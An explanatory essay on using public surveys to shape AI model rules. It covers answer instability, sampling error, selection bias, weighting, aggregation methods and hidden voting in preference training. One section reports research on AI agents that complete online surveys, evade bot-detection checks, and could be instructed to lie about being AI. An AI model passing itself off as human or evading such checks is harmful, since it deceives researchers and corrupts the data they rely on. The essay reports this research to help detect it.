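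Unstable answers matter less when the developer only needs a population's view, because people who switch in opposite directions partly cancel each other out. But switching still pulls majorities towards an even split. If 70 per cent of people lean towards an answer, and everyone answers against their own leaning 14 per cent of the time, a survey will find about 64 per cent support (0.7 × 86 + 0.3 × 14). Instability matters much more when a result depends on one person's answer, as with the CoVal criteria that only their author rated.

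Inconsistency in people's answers also limits how well any method can predict their choices. Someone who picks their usual option 86 per cent of the time will give matching answers on two occasions only 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). OpenAI could have measured this inconsistency for AI answers when it brought back earlier participants for the CoVal validation, but it gave them new sets of answers to rank. Including a few of the original sets would have shown how often people's choices stayed the same, and therefore how far improved criteria could close the gap between the rubric's predictions and those choices.

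### The same question in other samples

A claim that cultures differ in what they count as knowledge shows why a result needs repeating with other people. Many philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief until 1963, when Edmund Gettier described cases in which a justified belief is true only by luck. In one later example, Bob believes his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Unknown to him, someone stole the Buick, and Jill replaced it with a different American car. Philosophers overwhelmingly say Bob doesn't know she drives an American car.

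In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked students at Rutgers University whether a character named Bob "really knows" something or "only believes" it. Most Western students said that he only believes it, but most students of East Asian and South Asian background said that he really knows it. If the result was right, philosophers had based theories of knowledge on a judgement that might be specific to their own culture. The study became a founding text of experimental philosophy.

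Later studies found evidence against the 2001 result. *Gettier Across Cultures* cites contrary evidence that John Turri published in 2013 from Indian participants recruited online. In 2015, Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the car case and found no cultural difference. Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017) then tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and found Gettier cases that people in all four countries did not regard as knowledge. Stich's part in this work makes it more persuasive, because he had helped make the original claim. Agreement on some cases doesn't prove agreement on all of them, but the 2001 result now has little support.

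Other findings in the field have replicated more often. Twenty research teams in eight countries tried to repeat 40 experimental philosophy studies published between 2003 and 2015, and reported in 2018 that about 70 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Daily Nous' *Experimental Philosophy and the Replication Crisis* compares this with about 35 per cent in a similar project in psychology. With only 40 studies, the true rate for the field could plausibly be from about 55 to 85 per cent.

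A result can replicate even when the people in the study don't have stable opinions. Researchers have repeated the disease experiment many times, and people's answers still change with the wording. For a drafter, the main lesson of the Gettier studies is that apparent differences between groups may not replicate. If a small survey suggests that users in India and the United States want different behaviour from a model, the developer should repeat the survey before writing an exception for either country.

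### Opinions on matters people have not considered

People can also answer a question without having had an opinion beforehand. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that this was common in surveys about politics. Many Americans who answered the same policy questions several times over four years changed sides almost as if at random, and he called their answers "non-attitudes". George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested the idea more directly in a 1980 paper by asking residents about a Public Affairs Act that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on whether to repeal it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

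These people were not necessarily lying. Some may have guessed what such a law would do and answered from their general view of government. Similarly, a respondent asked whether a model should prioritise a business customer's instructions over a user's may answer from a general view of companies. The result would then be evidence of how much people trust business, but would offer very little guidance on how to order the instructions.

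Questions about a specification's internal structure are probably the most like the question about the invented law, since few people have thought about which rules a customer should be able to override. Microsoft's question about what should happen when several AI systems interact would have the same problem if the general public were asked it. Choosing between two decent sample answers is more like choosing between the controversial kidney pairs, where people understand the choice but find it close. Questions about behaviour that people have experienced, such as a chatbot that refuses or flatters, should produce the most stable answers.

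An unstable answer can still be useful to a drafter. If people switch between two ways of answering a grieving user because they like both, the developer can choose either or let the user decide. But people can find a choice close and still care a lot about it. The kidney participants may have switched because both patients had a strong claim, and someone torn between a user's privacy and safety may value both highly.

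### Checks for a survey about AI behaviour

A drafter can build most of the necessary checks into the survey itself.

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some items, in the same session and a week or two later | People who change their answer although the question has stayed the same | A misunderstanding that a person repeats every time |
| Randomise the order of questions, and of the options within each | Answers that depend on an earlier question or on an option's position | Influence from a briefing or introduction that everyone sees |
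| Give random groups different paraphrases of the rule | Support that depends on a particular phrase | A problem that all the paraphrases share |
| Ask what the rule would require in a simple case | People who agree with a rule they have misread | People who understand the rule but have never considered it |

One group could read the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", and another could read "Never discuss emotional topics without recommending professional help", which requires the same behaviour. With 500 people in each group, a difference of more than about six percentage points between their answers would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the second version used "suggest" instead of "recommend", a difference might only mean that people want a gentler rule.

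Repeated questions need some disguise, because people who recognise one may try to repeat their earlier answer. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the patients' positions and features for this reason. An organiser could likewise change the user's name and rearrange the sample answers without changing their content. Comparing repeats within one session with repeats a week apart would help separate momentary wavering from changes of opinion, including those that follow a discussion.

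An organiser might check comprehension by asking whether the rule requires a referral when a user says they are nervous about a first date. It does, because the rule says "always", and a respondent who answers otherwise has agreed to a different rule. The organiser should report results with and without the respondents who get this wrong, because excluding them changes who is in the sample. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded 67 of their 461 recruits for failing an attention check in the first session, and another 68 of the 356 who returned for the second.

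None of these checks identifies people who understand a rule but formed an opinion on it only because someone asked. An "I have no opinion on this" option lets them say so. The organiser could also ask about an invented feature of the model. If a third of respondents give an opinion on it, the organiser has reason to doubt their answers about real features that few of them have used.

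## Sampling: how many people, and which people

An answer that passes all these checks describes only the person who gave it. To say what a population wants, an organiser has to generalise from those who took part. The participants may be too few, so that chance distorts the result, or they may differ from the people who did not take part. Recruiting more participants reduces the effect of chance but does not correct for that difference.

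### The margin of error

Suppose that a share p of a population wants chatbots to recommend professional help, and an organiser asks n people picked at random. Count each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. The average answer in the population is p, and the variance of a single answer (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the typical error. In large samples, about 95 per cent of results fall within 1.96 typical errors of the truth, so

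margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, and pollsters usually quote it for that case.

| People picked at random | Margin of error at 50% |
|---|---|
| 1,000, a common size for a national survey | 3 points |
| 50, such as a small minority within that survey | 14 points |
| 16.7, the average number behind a CoVal prompt | 24 points |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. A survey of 1,000 can show what most people want but gives only a rough estimate for a group of 50 within it. If 60 per cent of the group and 50 per cent of everyone else want the referral, the gap could easily be due to chance. Larger subgroups have the same problem to a lesser degree. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), from a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research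 organisation NORC, gives margins of 5.4 points for Democrats and 8.2 for independents.

CoVal, OpenAI's collection of criteria for judging sample answers, is much less precise for a single prompt. If 10 of 17 participants rate a criterion positively, the true share could plausibly be from 35 to 82 per cent, and even that range is rough because the formula works poorly for such small groups. Averages over all 986 prompts are steadier, but a drafter who uses one prompt to settle a rule is relying on about 17 people.

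Anthropic's public constitution also rested on sparse data. Huang and colleagues collected 38,252 votes from 1,002 participants on 1,127 statements, which is 3.4 per cent of the 1,129,254 possible votes. That averages 34 votes per statement, for a margin of error of 17 points. The 275 statements that survived moderation probably received more votes each. But even if every vote had been on those 275, each would have had only about 139, or 70 from each of two equal groups. With 70 people, an observed 85 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points. Statements needed about 85 per cent in both groups to enter the constitution, so chance probably determined which of those near the cut-off became principles.

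### Anthropic's survey of 52,000 Americans

The Anthropic Public Record is large enough that chance has almost no effect on its national results. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic designed the survey as 52 separate samples, one for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The target was about 1,000 people for most samples and about 500 for six small ones. Within each sample, YouGov set quotas (fixed numbers of people to recruit) for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. The final samples ranged from 232 people in Alaska to 1,902 in New York.

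This design allows comparisons between states, but it distorts the national results unless the organisers correct for it. About one American in nine lives in California, but no state had more respondents than New York, which had 3.7 per cent, so Californians made up at most that share. Weighting makes each Californian count for about three people on average, and each Alaskan for about half a person. Anthropic also weighted the answers by age, gender, education and race or ethnicity.

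For a simple random sample of 51,993 people, the margin of error would be 0.43 points. Anthropic reports 0.6, because when some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer answers. The usual formula for the number of equally weighted answers that would be as precise is

effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If half of a sample of 1,000 had a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, CV² would be 0.25 and the effective sample size 800.

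The same drawback applies to other surveys, including the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,320 adults on AI (2026), the 1,100 interviews in YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025), and the June 2026 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). The figures in the last column of the table are approximate because they are calculated from each survey's stated margin, which is rounded.

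| Survey | Respondents | Margin without weighting | Stated margin | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Record | 51,993 | 0.43 | 0.6 | 27,000 |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 | 1.66 | 1.8 | 3,000 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 790 |
| YouGov | 1,100 | 2.95 | 3.9 | 630 |

It is worth losing about half of the effective sample to get a national figure that doesn't treat Alaska as if it had an eighth of New York's population. The stated margin still covers only the chance error of a random sample, not any bias that arises because YouGov's panellists are volunteers.

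### How the answer format shaped the results

The survey questions were about AI in general, so a drafter can learn more from the results about public concerns than about the wording of any rule. Forty-eight per cent of respondents put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 36 per cent chose helping people with disabilities. The most common worries were job losses (64 per cent), cognitive dependency (56) and misinformation (52). Seventy-one per cent supported government involvement in AI, including 79 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts to do so.

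The 64 and 48 per cent figures do not show that Americans are more afraid than hopeful, because the two questions had different formats. Anthropic rightly warns readers not to compare the two sets of numbers. Respondents could choose only three hopes from a list of 17, so the hopes could average at most 18 per cent, but they could flag as many of the 20 harms as they liked. The least common fear, AI going rogue, was at 27 per cent according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. That is higher than the 23 per cent for the third most common hope, a tie between technological progress and an easier life. If respondents had been limited to three harms, the fears could have averaged at most 15 per cent.

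The share of respondents counted as "worried" also depends on the cut-off, and different cut-offs can give different but accurate summaries of the same answers. Respondents rated each harm from 1 to 5, and Anthropic counted everyone who answered 2 ("somewhat worried") or higher. Suppose that 36 per cent had answered 1, 25 per cent 2, 15 per cent 3, 14 per cent 4 and 10 per cent 5. The share of worried people would be 64 per cent with Anthropic's cut-off, 39 per cent with a cut-off of 3, and 24 per cent with a cut-off of 4.

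Support for government involvement shrinks similarly when the question is more demanding. When asked about eight specific areas, a majority wanted government to have more than a minimal role in only two, privacy (56 per cent) and child safety (52 per cent). Many of the 71 per cent may therefore want little government involvement. A developer that cites such a survey should publish the full distribution of answers, because the choice of cut-off can move a result by 25 points, far more than the 0.6-point margin of error.

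### Selection error

Margins of error assume that taking part has nothing to do with the answer. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly what happens when it does. Give everyone in the population a 1 if the survey recorded their answer and a 0 if it didn't. The error in the sample average is then the covariance between this number and the answer, divided by n/N, the share of the population that took part. Rewriting the covariance as a correlation gives

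sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer, N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is 0.5 for an evenly split yes-or-no question. The formula is an identity, so it holds however people came to be in the sample, but it does require truthful answers.

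Nobody knows ρ for the Public Record, since no official record of Americans' worries exists to compare it with. As a hypothetical, take a correlation of 0.001, a population of 260 million, 52,000 respondents and an even split of opinion. The error is 0.001 × √4,999 × 0.5, or 3.5 percentage points, about six times the stated margin. The size of the random sample with the same typical error is

n / (N − n) × 1/ρ² = 0.0002 × 1,000,000 = 200.

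So 52,000 answers would be worth about as much as 200 random ones.

In this example, a correlation of 0.001 arises if 21.4 out of every 100,000 people who would say "yes" take part, compared with 18.6 out of every 100,000 who would say "no". The first rate is about 15 per cent higher, and people who like AI could easily be that much more willing than others to answer questions about it. If the organiser recruited ten times as many people in the same proportions, the result would still be 3.5 points too high, but the stated margin of error would fall to 0.2 points.

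Meng tested his formula on the 2016 US presidential election, where survey answers could be checked against the actual vote. In a large pre-election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would be about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination showed this more clearly, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's count.

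| Survey | Responses | How it found people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per round | Texts and emails to a random sample of households | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | A panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | 4.2 points |

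In April 2021, the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The CDC's count also had errors, but Bradley and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for an error of 10 per cent in either direction. Smaller surveys can be inaccurate too. Of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys they checked, two also missed the official figure.

The large surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, because vaccinated people's greater tendency to respond caused more bias as vaccination became a matter of choice. Constant bias is often easier to tolerate because it leaves the change from one round to the next correct. Anthropic plans to repeat the Public Record to track how attitudes change. If people's willingness to answer questions about AI becomes more closely tied to their opinion of it, the survey could show a change in public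 opinion that didn't happen.

### What quotas and weights can repair

The public input processes for AI models have left out large parts of almost any population. OpenAI's surveys missed people who don't read English, Anthropic's vote missed those who don't follow AI, and its interviews missed those who don't use Claude. Nearly all of these projects recruited through online panels, whose members have internet access and signed up to answer questions for money or points.

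An age quota guarantees the right number of people over 65, but not that they resemble other people over 65. Suppose that 30 per cent of people in every age group use chatbots, but half of the panel does, and that 40 per cent of users and 70 per cent of non-users want a model always to recommend professional help. True support is 61 per cent (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 70), but the panel shows 55 per cent, with or without age quotas. Weighting by chatbot use would correct the estimate to 61 per cent, provided that non-users in the panel think like non-users outside it.

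Weighting reduces precision, so it improves an estimate only if it removes enough bias to compensate. Meng's formula for weighted surveys uses the effective sample size in place of n. If weighting halves the effective sample size, as it roughly did in the Public Record, it has to reduce the correlation between taking part and the answer by about 30 per cent for the weighted estimate to be as accurate as the unweighted one.

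The vaccine surveys suggest that recruitment matters more than weighting. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, so people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points, which explains part of its error. But the Census Bureau weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey by age and gender alone, as the Facebook survey did. This raised its error by one point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey was off by 11 points in the same period.

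Recruiting a good sample has also become difficult. Pew Research Center picks its panellists at random, and 86 per cent of the panellists it approached for its June 2026 survey responded. But the response rate falls to 3 per cent when it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Random selection still helps, because researchers choose whom to invite and can follow up with those who don't answer, but non-response means the sample is still partly self-selected.

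An organiser can reduce error further by weighting on a variable closely related to the survey's subject. AP-NORC has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to the official vaccination count since June 2021, which removes the error on vaccination itself. For AI, the obvious variable is how often people use it. A developer could weight its respondents to match the national share of users found in a randomly recruited survey. Anthropic collected data on AI use for the Public Record but did not weight on it. If the panel contains too many frequent users, who are less worried, the national figures may understate how worried the public is.

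### Answers written by AI

Online panels may also contain respondents who are not people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys with coherent answers and evaded the checks meant to catch it. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human. He calls for surveys to verify that real people are taking part (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026).

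Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an AI agent can pass one survey far more easily than it can last in a panel whose operator tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. They also want researchers to distinguish such agents from people who use a chatbot to help them answer. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants, and *PNAS* rejected their letter. Their distinction is still sound, because an agent adds a respondent who doesn't exist, while a person using a chatbot may still hold the opinion they submit.

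The best available estimate of how many survey respondents are AI agents also involves a conflict of interest, because Prolific funded the study. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents under 13 conditions. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged 16 per cent of the 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, but fewer than 1 per cent of the other 4,800 or so. Most of the flagged responses were so poor that the lead author, Andrew Gordon, suspects scripted bots rather than chatbots. Westwood points out that outside researchers can't test the detector.

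In trials, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that humans had. With so few trials, the true rate of false alarms could be about 2 per cent. The 1 per cent might therefore contain no bots, but false alarms can't explain the 16 per cent. The trials also covered only five kinds of agent, so they are weak evidence of how well the detector would catch one designed to avoid detection. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors easily spot naive use of AI but do little better than chance against agents that play a consistent character. Combining clues about behaviour across the whole survey improved detection.

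People who paste in a chatbot's answer are probably the larger problem. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in crowd work that involves a lot of writing. OpenAI's participants wrote reasons and criteria, and Anthropic's wrote statements, which are tasks that people might hand to a chatbot. A model's opinion on how models should behave partly reflects the specification its developer trained it on, so the developer could receive its own text back as public opinion.

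The error from AI-written responses depends on their share of the sample and how one-sided they are. If 60 per cent of people support a rule and every AI-written response does, 1 per cent contamination raises the result to 60.4 per cent and 16 per cent contamination raises it to 66.4 per cent. A larger sample from the same source doesn't reduce this error. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends recording keystrokes, asking respondents about AI use and including open-ended attention checks. It also reports that browser agents often admitted to being AI and refused to answer, so asking is worthwhile, though it won't expose an agent instructed to lie. Recording keystrokes may put off people who care about privacy, which would introduce a new selection error on a question about privacy.

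Careless people may spoil more online survey data than bots do, according to researchers quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, who have traced poor responses to real people. AP-NORC removed 83 interviews from its July 2026 poll because respondents rushed, skipped at least half of the questions or gave the same answer to every item in a grid.

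### Which population to ask

Even with a perfect sample, the developer has to decide whose opinion it should seek. In the example about professional help, users reject the rule by 60 to 40, while the population as a whole supports it by 61 to 39. Both figures are unbiased, but they describe different populations.

Users have a strong claim to a say in defaults that affect only them. But "users" is ambiguous, since an organiser could count each account once, give more weight to people who use the model all day, or include people who have stopped using it.

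The citizens of one country are a natural choice to survey about a rule that depends on that country's laws or politics, such as how a model should discuss an election. They also share institutions through which they can object. But the large developers train models for many countries at once. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 per cent of the world's people.

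The widest group is everyone affected, which suits rules whose effects reach people who never use a chatbot. Such people can lose a job to an AI agent, appear in an AI-written smear or live under a government that a model helped to win power. No one has a list of everyone affected to sample from. Some are children, and others will be affected only by later models. An organiser would also have to decide whether to give people a rule barely affects the same weight as people it could ruin.

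Statistics can't determine which population a developer should consult, because every quantity in Meng's formula assumes that a population has already been chosen. The people in Anthropic's interviews might represent active Claude users fairly well and the adults of their 159 countries very badly. Weighting can turn a result for one population into an estimate for another, but someone still has to choose the target population. Huang and colleagues therefore want each project to define its public explicitly, so that nobody mistakes one public for all of humanity.

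A developer can at least learn where the choice of population matters by reporting results for several populations. The heaviest AI users and the American public gave nearly the same answer on government involvement, so a developer need not choose between them on that question. On the professional help rule, the developer would have to explain why the people who receive the advice should or should not have more say than everyone else.

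## Disagreement among respondents and ways to combine answers

Choosing a population doesn't settle what its members want, because they may disagree. Suppose 100 people rate a criterion for a good answer on CoVal's scale from −10 to 10, and 60 give it +3 while 40 give it −4. The mean is (60 × 3 − 40 × 4) / 100 = +0.2, so a rubric based on mean ratings keeps the criterion and rewards answers that satisfy it. A hundred nearly indifferent people could produce the same mean, but here 40 people want the model to do the opposite. If three of the 60 switched to −4, the mean would fall just below zero and the rubric would penalise answers that satisfy the criterion. A majority vote would keep the criterion in both cases, while a rule that lets any large group veto a criterion would drop it in both.

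### How the choice of raters changes the winner

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, measured how much ratings depend on who gives them. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. Two conversations could be about anything, two were about the participant's values, and two were about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. Participants rated 68,371 answers in total.

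The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 participants could not reliably separate the top ten models. The ranking also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

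Kirk and colleagues let randomly drawn panels of Americans pick the model with the highest average rating, and checked how well the choice suited everyone else. Panels of 100 men chose less well for the whole US sample than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people chose better for the whole sample, but worse for its non-white members. A developer who looked only at the overall average would therefore have preferred the all-white panel.

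No choice of panel could have given most people their favourite model. Even the model Americans chose most often had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer.

People within the same country also disagree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India four answers to everyday prompts. Two answers expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, one was balanced, and one was a model's default. In every country, the typical participant's choices averaged out near the balanced position, but many participants leaned towards each combination of values. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41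 per cent of participants' scores. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that values vary much more within countries than between them.

Smaller groups are divided as well. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did. The percentages come from a regression and presumably refer to odds. But agreement about toxicity among people in the same group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer that replaced the national average with an average for women or conservatives would still hide most of the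 disagreement.

### Noise, different readings and real disagreement

Two people can give different ratings without wanting different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise if it comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and as signal if it comes from people's beliefs and experiences.

The simplest test for noise is to check whether people rate the same thing consistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in PRISM where someone had rated nearly the same exchange twice, and in 20 per cent of them the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive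 the second. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical exchanges and judged that the person had no real preference in 57 per cent of them. That figure doesn't apply to PRISM's ratings in general, because it covers only inconsistent cases.

In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The consistent raters also saw more harm, by 13 points out of 100 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. Another possibility is that people who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent, in which case the filter would remove lenient people's opinions along with the noise.

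It is harder to detect when people read a question differently, because a person can misread it the same way every time. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the instructions PRISM participants wrote for an ideal model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. But some participants wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted the model to include unpopular views. These people would all vote for a "be truthful" rule but disagree about the answers it should produce.

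Much of the remaining disagreement has little to do with morality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two large collections of paired answers and found that raters clearly disagreed on 39 per cent of pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other. In samples of these disagreements, the length of the answers played a part in about 40 per cent, an ambiguous prompt in about 20 per cent, and whether to comply or refuse in only 4 or 5 per cent. A developer can address disagreements over length by letting users choose it, and those caused by ambiguous prompts by having the model ask what the user means.

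Respondents may interpret a rule the same way and answer consistently but still disagree about whether they want it. The developer then needs a way to combine their answers.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can fail to produce a winner even when every individual has clear preferences. Suppose a model could respond to a grieving user by recommending professional help, asking whether the user would like suggestions, or only listening. Three groups of equal size rank these responses differently.

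| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Recommend | Ask | Listen |
| Group 2 | Ask | Listen | Recommend |
| Group 3 | Listen | Recommend | Ask |

Two thirds of people prefer recommending to asking, two thirds prefer asking to listening, and two thirds prefer listening to recommending. Whichever rule the developer adopts, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative. If the organiser holds a vote between two rules and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

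The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered methods that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking, and set four conditions that seem reasonable:

- The method produces a consistent ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two, and not on what they think of a third.
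- No single person's ranking always prevails.

With at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no method meets all four conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options meets the last three but fails the first, because it can produce a cycle.

Despite the theorem, majority voting works if there are only two options. With an odd number of voters, it also works if the options lie on a scale and each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite. In the example, listening, asking and recommending run from least to most interventionist, and the cycle arises because Group 3 ranks the middle option last. If that group ranked asking second, asking would beat both alternatives by two to one. An organiser can check whether respondents' preferences fit a scale in this way before assuming that there is no majority view.

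Arrow's result also concerns rankings, so it does not rule out methods that use the strength of people's preferences. But those methods have to assume that one person's +3 means as much as another's. A specification doesn't always need a collective ranking, since it can leave some choices to the user. The theorem does rule out any method that gives a drafter all four guarantees for every possible set of rankings. The drafter has to decide which to give up, preferably before seeing the responses, because afterwards it would be easy to pick the method that gives the result the company wanted.

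Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (*AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, 2026) propose judging deployed AI systems in the same way, as mechanisms that turn many people's preferences into one outcome. They point out that developers make collective choices at every stage, including what data to collect and what objective to train for, but usually combine conflicting preferences implicitly or not at all.

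### The vote inside preference training

Ordinary training on human comparisons is a case of such implicit voting. A preference model learns a score u for each answer, usually on the assumption that people choose answer a over answer b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

If raters have different values and the model has no data on who made each choice, it has to fit one set of scores to all the raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that the scores will then rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

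Suppose 100 raters rank three answers: one offering only listening, one with a warm referral to a counsellor, and one with a stock referral. Sixty prefer them in that order. The other 40 put the warm referral first, the stock referral second and listening last.

| Answer | Preferred to listening | Preferred to warm referral | Preferred to stock referral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
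| Warm referral | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Stock referral | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The warm referral gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of raters prefer listening. This may be a decent compromise, since nobody ranks the warm referral last. But if the developer had left out the stock referral, listening would have won by 60 to 40. Including an answer that nobody ranks first changed the winner, which violates Arrow's third condition. Whoever writes the sample answers can therefore influence the trained model without changing anyone's opinion.

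Raters can also influence the result by misstating their preferences. If the 60 people who like listening claimed to prefer the stock referral to the warm one, the warm referral's average would drop to 40 per cent, the stock referral's would rise to 50, and listening, still at 60, would win.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. If the information makes 80 per cent of users worse off by one point and the other 20 per cent better off by ten, the average benefit is +1.2 points. But 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the model learns to omit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit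 from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous in other cases.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a model flexible enough to learn any scores, so real training will follow it only roughly. It may also apply to written principles. In Anthropic's 2022 method, a feedback model compares two answers under a randomly drawn principle, but the preference model trained on these comparisons isn't given the principle. If two principles conflict, something like a Borda count may determine which answer is preferred, without any drafter having considered the conflict.

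Preference models can also hide disagreement among raters. *Diverging Preferences* reports that standard models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed. Models that learned a range of scores for each answer were better at identifying divisive cases. Developers could use such a model to find prompts on which the specification needs more thought, though they couldn't decide what to write from the range alone.

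### Choosing what goes into the text

A drafter can avoid conflict by keeping only what most groups accept, as Polis does with group-aware consensus and CoVal-core does by removing incompatible criteria. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) measured how many participants approved of nothing in a small selection of opinions about protest. Americans had written and voted on the opinions, and software estimated the missing votes. Five opinions picked at random left fewer than 5 per cent of participants with nothing they approved of on questions the researchers classed as consensual, but more than 20 per cent on controversial ones. So a drafter can easily find common ground on questions where almost any selection would do, but on the others, dropping contested items leaves gaps in the text, as it did in Anthropic's public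 constitution.

Another way to combine answers is to measure each option's support in the group that likes it least, then choose the option for which that support is highest. This is meant to protect the worst-off group. Hafid and colleagues tested a rule that ranks opinions by their lowest approval among political groups. It found the most broadly acceptable opinions and represented more people than picking the most popular ones. But the rule requires information about participants' politics and, like Polis's ranking, can give a small group a lot of power. If a group making up 5 per cent of people strongly dislikes every option except refusal, the model may have to refuse everyone. When groups are small, chance errors in their ratings can also determine which one counts as worst off.

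Proportional selection represents each sufficiently large group in the result, instead of looking for statements that suit all groups. The basic condition, justified representation, applies when n people choose k statements. If a group of at least n/k people all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve a statement in the selection.

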